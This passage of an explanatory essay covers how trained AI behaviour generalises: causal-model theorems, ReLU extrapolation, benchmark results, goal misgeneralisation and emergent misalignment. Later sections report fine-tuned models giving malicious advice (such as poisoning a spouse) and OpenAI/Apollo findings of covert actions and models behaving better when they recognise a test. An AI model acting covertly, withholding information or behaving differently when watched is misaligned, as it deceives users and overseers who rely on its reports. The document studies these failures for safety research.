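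### From robust behaviour back to a causal model

Some researchers make the stronger claim that only causal knowledge can support expectations in new conditions. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) presents a theorem that any learner with guarantees under changed conditions must encode causal structure, at least implicitly. The proof assumes that a feature whose relation to the outcome never varies must be causal. The gauge is a counterexample. As long as nobody interferes with it, the relation of rain and reading to the level stays the same when the rainfall changes, even though the reading is an effect of the level. The guarantee for very smooth functions in the previous section was also stated without reference to causes. Fokoué's result comes closer to showing that a guarantee requires some relation to remain stable.

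Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a more careful result about agents, which are systems that choose actions, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Their argument runs in the opposite direction from the rest of this section. They start with an agent that makes good decisions under a large range of changes, and show that its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities.

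A simplified case shows how this works. An agent has to bet each day on whether a riverside car park will flood, and it scores a point if it is right. Experimenters want to know p, the probability of a flood after someone shuts a gate upstream. They tell the agent that someone will shut the gate with probability q, and will otherwise flood the car park on purpose. The probability of a flood is then

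qp + (1 − q)

and the best bet is "flood" as long as this is above one half. The experimenters raise q gradually and see the agent switch to "no flood" at q = 0.625. At that point 0.625p + 0.375 = 0.5, so p = 0.2. They have found the effect of shutting the gate from the agent's bets alone. If the agent is only nearly optimal and switches somewhere between 0.6 and 0.65, the estimate of p lies between 0.17 and 0.23. Similar bets about other variables would show which ones affect which.

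The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent's decision must not influence the variables it bets on, just as a bet doesn't affect the river. Different changes must call for different decisions, since otherwise one fixed habit would always be best and would reveal nothing. The agent must also be told what has changed, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that must first notice a change, such as a stuck gauge.

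In 2025 Richens and colleagues proved a related theorem for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. If an agent can reliably reach a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, we can estimate from its choices how probable each result of each action is. For example, a robot might have to choose between two goals, having a lever work at most k times in 100 pulls or having it work more than k times. If it switches from the second goal to the first when k rises past about 30, it is treating the lever as working about 30% of the time. The estimate becomes more accurate as the goals take more steps and the agent fails less often. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, that the rules of its surroundings stay fixed, and that it can get from any situation to any other. It doesn't apply to agents that only plan one step ahead.

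In both theorems, an agent "has a model" if an outsider could work out the causal or predictive facts from its choices. This definition doesn't require a recognisable representation of those facts inside the network, and finding out whether there is one would take experiments on the network's internal workings.

The theorems also do not justify trust in a particular agent. They assume an agent that copes with a whole family of changes, while a test record covers only the changes that someone has tried. An agent that handled fifty changes well may have learned the causal graph or fifty separate responses, and those fifty tests cannot distinguish the two. The theorems are more useful for identifying when an expectation is unjustified. If the training data are compatible with two causal graphs that call for different decisions after some change, and the agent has no other information about which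 graph is right, then nobody is justified in expecting the right decision after that change, however well the agent has done so far.

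## Extrapolation and the recombination of learned parts

An agent that has learned the causal graph may be able to recombine the graph's parts to handle a new change, whereas learning fifty separate responses does not prepare an agent for a fifty-first change. Much of what people ask of models involves new combinations of familiar features, such as a heavy parcel to the country when the courier's log contains heavy parcels to town and light parcels to the country. A case can also be new because a quantity falls outside its previous range, such as a 40-kilogram parcel when the heaviest in the log weighed 25 kilograms.

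Both parcels lie outside the support of the training distribution, so the log is compatible with any answer, and the prediction depends on the model's inductive bias. Accuracy on the 40-kilogram parcel depends on how the model continues a curve past its last data point. For the heavy country parcel, it depends on whether the model has learned separate effects of weight and destination, and whether those effects combine in the same way for unlogged parcels.

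### Straight lines beyond the data

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains how standard networks continue a curve beyond their training data. These networks consist of ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A single unit's graph is flat on one side of a bend and slopes on the other, and a simple network adds up many such graphs.

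Suppose the true relation is y = x², the training inputs lie between 0 and 3, and training has produced the three-unit network

f(x) = r(x) + 2r(x − 1) + 2r(x − 2)

| x | True value x² | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 25 | 19 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 |

Between 0 and 3, the network is never off by more than 0.25. Its last bend is at x = 2, and it follows the straight line 5x − 6 for all larger x. More examples from the same range would help very little. A larger network could match the curve perfectly up to 3, where the slope is 6, but if it continued in a straight line from there, it would predict 51 at x = 10.

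The predictions of any network with finitely many ReLU units must eventually follow a straight line, but they could bend further beyond the data first. Xu and colleagues' theorem describes how soon the bending stops in two-layer networks under an idealised form of training, in which the network is infinitely wide and the steps are infinitely small. Along any line leading away from the origin, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, and the difference between them shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly straight as soon as they left the training range. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots.

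ReLU networks can extrapolate a linear function, but only if the training data cover enough directions. For example, a single unit r(x) fits y = x perfectly on positive numbers but gives 0 for −5. Xu and colleagues proved that if the data surround the origin in every direction, the idealised network approaches the correct linear function everywhere as the number of examples grows. When they held one input constant in training, or allowed some inputs only one sign, errors outside the training range were much larger. They compare this to a photo collection that lacks some combinations of features because camels appear only in deserts.

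Engineers who know the shape of the relation can build it in. If the network receives x² as an input, it only has to learn a straight line. A more useful example is finding the shortest route across a road map. The distance to a junction is the minimum, over its neighbours, of the distance to the neighbour plus the length of the connecting road. Taking the minimum is not linear, so a network that has to approximate it with ReLU units can do so within the training range but will probably fail outside it. If engineers build the minimum into the network's structure, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that networks designed this way could handle larger maps and longer roads than those in training.

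We can justify trusting such a network because we know how distances work, which no set of training maps could prove. The rates that Adcock and colleagues derived for very smooth functions also depend on this kind of knowledge.

### Familiar parts in new wholes

Schoolchildren learn to add long numbers column by column. Each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. A child who knows these cases and passes the carry to the left can add any of the roughly 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers. Similarly, a training set of five-digit sums can easily include every case needed for 20-digit sums, even though none of its sums as a whole resembles a 20-digit one.

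Guarantees for new cases from the same source can therefore apply to the parts of a problem even when the whole problem comes from a different source. If a learner gets at most one column in 1,000 wrong, and the columns of the new sums have the same distribution as the old ones, then at most 2% of 20-digit sums will contain an error. Longer sums are more likely to contain one. With 2,000 columns and independent errors at that maximum rate, about 86% of the sums would be wrong.

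This reasoning assumes that the learner adds column by column, rather than by another method that gives the same results on short sums. It also assumes that the world combines the parts in the new case as it did in the old ones. A good score on five-digit sums proves neither assumption. The second fails for bleach and ammonia, which each clean a floor but give off toxic gas when mixed. Learners may also combine parts wrongly, as the chatbots in *The Model Says Walk* seemed to do when they treated the distance and the purpose of the trip as considerations to add together, although the purpose should have overruled the distance.

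*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a controlled experiment that shows how misleading a good score can be. It uses the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a frame with one empty square until they are in order. A fixed algorithm solved a million random boards, and Bhatia wrote out each solution as the starting board followed by the moves. He then trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, from scratch on these solutions alone to predict the next symbol.

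The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, and in 2,996 cases it made exactly the moves the algorithm would have made. Memorization can't explain this, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards and the training set contained about one in ten million of them. But when Bhatia gave the model a board one move from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

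Only about one random board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so the training set probably contained no easy starting boards. Every training solution passes through nearly solved boards, so the model had seen the last move of a solution a million times, but always after a long series of other moves. A person who understood the puzzle could make that move at any point. The model's skill depended on where the move came in the sequence, and testing it on more random boards would almost never have revealed this.

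### Reasoning steps in an artificial language

Language models often write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A model might be able to solve a new problem this way if each step is familiar. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this idea with an artificial language so that they knew exactly what the training data contained.

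The language has strings of letters and two operations. "Code" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, and "Slide" moves the first letter to the end. Code turns COLD into PBYQ, and Slide turns it into OLDC. The models have to apply two operations in a row and write down both the intermediate string and the result. They got everything right in 100% of cases when the test used the same pairs of operations as the training, but in 0% when it used an operation that training had never included.

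The most relevant tests use familiar operations in an unfamiliar pair or order.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate step right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code–Code, Code–Slide, Slide–Code | Slide–Slide | 100% | 0.01% |
| Code–Slide, Slide–Code, Slide–Slide | Code–Code | 100% | 0.01% |
| Code–Slide | Slide–Code | 0% | 100% |
| Slide–Code | Code–Slide | 0% | 100% |

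In the second row, the models had used Code as a first step and as a second step, but never twice in the same problem. The correct answer for COLD is COLD, since moving each letter 13 places twice takes it through the whole alphabet. According to Zhao and colleagues, the models instead followed the most similar pair from training, so they would turn COLD into PBYQ and then slide it to get BYQP.

The last two rows show the opposite mistake. Code and Slide give the same result in either order, so a model that performs them in the order it learned gets the right answer even when that order is wrong. Anyone who graded only the answers would conclude that the model could handle the new order.

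Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Inserting an irrelevant symbol into the problem reduced accuracy too, especially when the symbol was among the letters or in the names of the operations.

The models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial systems, so the results may not apply to those systems. However, the researchers found the same pattern at every size they tried, and saw similar trends when they fine-tuned two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the artificial language. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because nobody outside the companies knows what the largest models have trained on.

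The narrow training seems a more serious problem than the size of the models. The three pairs of operations fit the rule "do the first operation, then the second", but they fit three separate recipes equally well, and little in the training favored the general rule. A commercial model's training data includes people combining a huge number of operations in different ways, which makes learning a separate recipe for each combination much less efficient. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that little may be missing, because the models quickly learned the new pair once examples of it made up about 15 in every 100,000.

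They also support their view with a theorem in which the bound on the new risk grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. But that distance is at its maximum when none of the new cases occur in training, and the bound then allows any error rate from 0 to 100%. The distance would also be at its maximum for a child who moves from five-digit to 20-digit sums and gets them all right. The theorem is therefore compatible with failure on new combinations but doesn't predict it.

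### Orbits without gravity

People sometimes hope that a model will discover the underlying parts for itself if it has to predict enough data. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets very accurately, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also applies to falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network would also move from describing orbits to finding the force that explains them.

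They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, the force is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. They searched for the formula that best described the network's answers, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One of these was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly.

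That comparison is a little unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so the positions contained very little information about planetary mass. No learner could have predicted the size of the force accurately without that information. But the positions do show the distance, and a network that had found the law should at least have predicted a force that fell as the distance grew.

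Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on the board game Othello, where the underlying state is the board. They took a network trained to predict legal moves and fine-tuned it to draw the board after a series of moves. It often drew a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Telling two such boards apart doesn't help predict the next legal move, so the original training didn't reward it. But it does matter for new tasks, such as determining which player has more pieces, and networks that tracked the board better also did better on such tasks.

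These results show that near-perfect predictions are poor evidence that a model has found a general law. To test whether it has, researchers have to give it a new task that uses the same law and see how it extrapolates from a few examples. The results don't prove that prediction can never lead to a general law. They also don't contradict the theorems by Richens and colleagues. Those theorems are about agents that cope with a wide range of changes or goals, and these networks had only learned to predict sequences.

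### Unfamiliar games

The models in these experiments are small or narrowly trained, and some results from 2026 look very different. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by trial and error what the controls do and how to win. The designers use only ideas that everyone is supposed to know, such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and avoid letters, numbers and similarities to existing games. They also check the games against each other. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), two games are probably too similar if a single program that solves both is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

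Twenty-five of the 135 games are public. The private ones are harder and deliberately use different mechanics. The score for each level is the number of actions a typical successful person needed divided by the number the model needed, squared and capped. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A model's score can therefore rise because it wins more games or because it wins them in fewer actions.

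When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two later models failed. Opus 4.7 settled confidently on a wrong theory of a game. GPT-5.5 kept treating an unfamiliar game as if it were Tetris, Frogger or Pong. Both are failures of recombination, in which the model applies a familiar whole instead of arranging learned parts in a new way.

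Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% (Alberto, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*), and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard interface that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9% with an interface that retains the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With this second interface, Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It wrote compact notes on each game, including the positions of objects and the rules for moving them, and used them to plan its moves.

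The model scored 62.7% in one case and 99.9% in the other, although it had learned exactly the same things in both. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. A low score in unfamiliar conditions can therefore result from how testers connect the model to the task, for example by discarding its reasoning after every move, rather than from a failure to generalise.

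### Problems nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematics problems are another kind of unfamiliar case. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test made up of 68 of the hundreds of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website about the questions, chose ones that seemed especially difficult and interesting. Nobody had a solution to any of the 68 in August 2026, so a model that finished training before then can't have memorised one.

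This precaution is necessary. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom, who had listed the problems as open, objected that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature that he hadn't known about.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17. That total includes attempts with larger budgets and solutions from outside Epoch, many of them from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October, so it isn't a success rate for any one model.

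The models have to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. That check is the reason to believe a proof, whatever the model's record. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, as Bloom did for the statements that Epoch had translated automatically. The record matters only for predicting whether a model will solve the next problem, and two out of 68 is a reason to expect failure on that budget.

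The new solutions may be made of known parts. Epoch gave the systems an offline library of 476,000 mathematical papers, and a proof in Lean combines definitions and theorems that mathematicians have already established. These results are therefore good evidence that current systems can sometimes combine known parts in ways nobody had before. The networks in Zhao and colleagues' experiment couldn't do this even with two operations.

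### Transfer or a wider training range

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 could mean that a model can cope with unfamiliar games in general, or that its developers extended the training data until such games were no longer unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could do this. They ask a model to invent similar tasks and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train on the successful attempts, and repeat this millions of times. The new test cases then resemble something in the training data, even if none is a copy.

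ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests, which use numbers to represent grids of coloured squares. In one case, Gemini 3 correctly called the number 3 green, although the prompt mentioned neither colours nor the name of the test.

For ARC-AGI-3, the evidence is mixed. Work on Opus 5 continued after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its score with results on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics, but Opus 4.8 beat it on a game that combined its rules in a more unusual way. Ning considers this consistent with training on data from that genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

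On the other side, *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* reports that the model completed a privately written game that earlier models had failed to complete, by revising its theories when they failed. This result covers only one game, and derekjames mentions in *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* that the author had adjusted the software around the model the night before.

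The two explanations lead to different predictions. If success depends on the training range, errors should be common on cases that are rare in the training data, even easy ones. That was the pattern with the 15 puzzle. If a model has learned the parts and how to combine them, errors should instead increase with difficulty, such as the number of steps. Researchers can distinguish between the explanations by testing easy problems in unusual forms and by checking the steps as well as the answer.

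Researchers can also compare how much models improve on a published test format and on an unpublished one that people find equally hard. Suppose an old model scores 5% on both, and its successor scores 60% on the published format and 15% on the other. Most of the improvement is specific to the published format. If the successor instead scores 60% and 55%, it has probably learned something more general. This comparison doesn't require access to the training data, which companies rarely disclose, but it works only until the second format becomes public too.

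The distinction is partly one of degree. Every success in new conditions depends on something the model has met before. If old and new cases had nothing in common, the no-free-lunch theorems would apply and no learner could be expected to beat guessing. ARC Prize's designers wanted the basic ideas in the games to be familiar and only their arrangement to be new. Even if Astra practised on millions of similar games, it learned, among other things, how to discover the rules of a game it hasn't seen. That justifies some confidence about further games of this kind, but much less about situations that lack their fixed rules and definite goals, a limit ARC Prize acknowledges.

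A program can also check whether a model has succeeded at Lean proofs and ARC-AGI-3 games, so developers can produce almost unlimited practice material for both. Extending the training range is much harder for tasks without such a check, such as advising on a business plan, and success on them would be better evidence of transfer. First scores on a new type of test are also informative, because developers have had little chance to train for its format. GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on ARC Prize's two earlier tests and 7.8% on the third, although some of that drop came from how its memory was handled. A high score on the next such test on the day of its release would be stronger evidence of transfer than any further gain on ARC-AGI-3.

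## How trained behaviour carries over in language models and agents

A high score on unfamiliar games is evidence of what a model can do. People who let a model write their code or handle their files also want to know how it will use its abilities, and they usually infer this from its behaviour in training and tests. That inference can be wrong even when the abilities carry over perfectly.

### The coin at the end of the level

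Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for certain results and makes the actions that led to them more likely. The agent earned points only for reaching the coin, which gave it 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

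The reward was specified correctly, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But in every training level, "get the coin" and "run to the right" call for the same moves and earn the same 10 points. Training adjusts the parameters only in response to rewards the agent receives, so it had no basis for favouring one goal over the other. As with "green" and "grue", which one the agent learned depended on inductive bias. Running right is probably easier to learn, since the agent doesn't have to find the coin in the picture.

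Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts aimlessly in new conditions. They use "goal" to describe behaviour, and their formal definition compares how probable the agent's path is if it is heading for some goal with how probable it is if it is only following a fixed set of responses. In a small grid world, this comparison gave a 99.99% probability that an agent that walked to the target's old position was goal-directed, and a 7% probability for an agent that got lost from a new starting point.

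Identifying which goal an agent has learned is harder. To test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

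More varied training helps if the variety separates the goals. The CoinRun levels already differed in layout, which taught the agent to handle new obstacles but not whether its goal was the coin or the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it far less often in the test. An agent that missed all of those coins would still average 9.8 points instead of 10, but training can use that 0.2-point difference to correct the agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was also enough.

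Other goals were harder to separate. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When the cheese was instead placed at random within an area around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the area was quite large. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in its training had determined whether colour or shape mattered.

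### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In CoinRun, the researchers knew in advance which two goals they had confused, but carry-over in language models can be much harder to foresee. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also changed its answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned answer conflicts with what the developers want from the model, for example by encouraging harm. *Nature* published a version of the paper in January 2026.

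Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers collected 6,000 requests for code, such as a function that copies a file, each with a reply that contained a security flaw. Neither the request nor the reply mentioned the flaw. The researchers fine-tuned several models on these examples, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then asked the models ordinary questions. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, one reply suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

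| What GPT-4o was fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing further (original model) | 0% |
| Insecure code, with no mention of the flaw | 20% on eight selected questions, about 6% on a wider set |
| Secure code | No broad misalignment |
| Insecure code that the user requested for teaching | No broad misalignment |

The 6% from the wider set of 48 questions is the better estimate for a new question. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) point out that Betley and colleagues fixed that set in advance but picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. The effect also varied between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer misaligned answers than GPT-4o, and the smaller GPT-4o mini gave none to the ordinary questions. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread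 harmful behaviours* (2026) said the rate reached about 50% in some newer models.

Fine-tuning does not seem to have simply removed the model's safety training. The code-trained model refused to give a recipe for napalm, and it gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

The teaching control is the most informative one. Its replies also contained insecure code, and only the requests differed, with users saying they wanted flawed code for a class. The habit of writing insecure code therefore can't have been all that carried over. The request affects what a flaw suggests about the code's author, who seems careless or malicious if nobody asked for it but helpful if a teacher did.

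A simplified calculation shows how much the user's request could matter. Suppose a model's replies are a mixture of two characters, a helpful one with a weight of 99.9% and a malicious one with a weight of 0.1%. When the user asks for ordinary code, the helpful character inserts a flaw 5% of the time and the malicious one 90% of the time. Each flawed example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 90/5 = 18, so three examples raise its weight from 0.1% to 85%. When the user asks for a flaw, both characters supply one 90% of the time, so the ratio is 1 and the weights stay the same however many examples there are.

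Real training is far less abrupt than this, since 6,000 examples produced misaligned answers only some of the time. But Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the underlying idea in *Inoculation Prompting*. Before fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, they added an instruction to every example saying that the model was a malicious, evil assistant. When tested without the instruction, the model still wrote insecure code, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. An instruction that described the code's flaws also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention them did not.

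Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the flawed code less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model as a whole. They also found broad misalignment after training on harmless but unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The same instruction reduced this misalignment too, although it is less obvious why such tastes would suggest malice.

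### Internal features behind the change

If this explanation is right, something inside the network should correspond to the malicious character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first reproduced the effect by training GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not produce it.

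They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into many features. These features are patterns inside the network, unlike the input features of earlier sections. The search had three steps.

1. They measured 2.1 million features while the model answered test questions, before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 that looked most interesting given how much their activity had increased.
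2. They strengthened each of these features artificially in the original model and checked whether its answers became misaligned.
3. They weakened the most effective ones in the fine-tuned models and checked whether the answers improved.

Ten features passed both tests. Wang and colleagues call the most effective one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed as a result.

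Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models whose parameters are public. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening one brought misaligned models back almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The original training on web text may therefore have already linked bad code to bad characters, and fine-tuning may only have strengthened that link.

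*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival account, in which fine-tuning erodes the alignment that earlier training put in place. Consistent with this account, Schreiber and Goldstein report that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Erosion of safety training can't explain that result, though both processes could be at work in ordinary models.

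Training a model on programming can change its advice about marriage if both depend on the same internal feature. This also helps explain why the carry-over surprised people, since the two subjects seem unrelated. Wang and colleagues could tell aligned models from misaligned ones by the activity of the toxic persona feature, which sometimes indicated misalignment before the models' test answers did.

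The same mechanism can also be useful. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and restored its good behaviour by training it further on only about 200 harmless examples. Examples on subjects unrelated to alignment also worked.

### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, to account for damage that any fine-tuning might do. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only two showed it in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in only one run.

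Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training. The models usually learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. That seems too strong as a general claim, because avoiding misalignment in the other two runs meant losing 13% and 25% of what the models had learned about the task.

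A larger comparison found the effect in smaller models too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. If a behaviour's rate was r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its shift is

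(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the behaviour now occurs every time. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. Control models, fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts, hardly changed.

This doesn't really contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because most of the 13 datasets contained something other than code. After training on insecure code, the eight models averaged 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, but their answers had become more discriminatory, with a shift of 0.18. With that shift, a model that discriminated in 10% of its answers before would do so in 26% afterwards. A model can therefore score low on the usual questions even though some other behaviour has changed.

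The results at both ends of the ranking also need cautious interpretation. Ministral-3-14B lost almost seven percentage points on ordinary ability tests, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. The fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual network, which may explain why so little changed. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, although Schreiber and Goldstein had found that repeated runs can give different results.

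Other language models graded the answers in these studies. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different model grades the same answers, or when researchers change the threshold for counting an answer as bad. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that vague concepts and fragile datasets have led researchers to read too much into such behaviour. Emergent misalignment seems to be real, given the controls and the number of independent replications, but its frequency in an untested model is very uncertain. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, add that clean results on standard questions, whether after a remedy or in the teaching control, don't rule out misbehaviour in other contexts.

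### Training against covert actions

Developers hope that good behaviour will spread as readily as bad behaviour. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published an experiment on this. They studied covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that the user should have. eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* reports that they found such actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

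Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety principles before it acts. In test environments unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*.

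A thirtyfold reduction in covert actions in unfamiliar environments is strong evidence that the training taught something more general than how to behave in the training cases. Some failures remained, a few of them serious. At a rate of 0.4%, a million similar tasks would include 4,000 covert actions. The test environments were chosen to provoke such actions, so neither figure is an estimate of how often they happen in ordinary use.

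The models often recognised that they were being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and they did so more often after the training. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the researchers showed this recognition to be one cause of the lower rates. Part of the improvement could therefore disappear in real use.

We can work out how much of the drop recognition could explain. Before the training, o3 acted covertly in 13% of all runs. Since recognition lowers the rate, the rate in runs without recognition must have been at least 13%. Suppose the training left that rate unchanged and only made recognition more common. If s is the share of runs in which the trained model recognises the test, the overall rate is then at least

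(1 − s) × 13%

This can be as low as 0.4% only if s is at least 97%. So either the trained model recognised nearly every test, or its behaviour also improved on tests it didn't recognise.

The rate in use could still be well above 0.4%. If o3 recognised 90% of the tests and never acted covertly in those, the whole 0.4% came from the remaining tenth, where the rate was 4%. That is ten times the reported figure, though less than a third of the original one. (The calculation assumes that the tests it recognised were otherwise like the rest.)

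### From conversations to tasks

Much safety training consists of short conversations, while an agent may work through a long series of steps with access to files, email or a web browser. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind using such training for agents. One is that good behaviour will carry over to real situations. The other, which gets less attention, is that it will continue when developers connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it act. The paper cites a case where standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

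Safe behaviour may also be harder to generalise than unsafe behaviour. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate one that carried out tasks without regard to safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but on new tasks the models that had learned from the safe teacher had considerably more difficulty.

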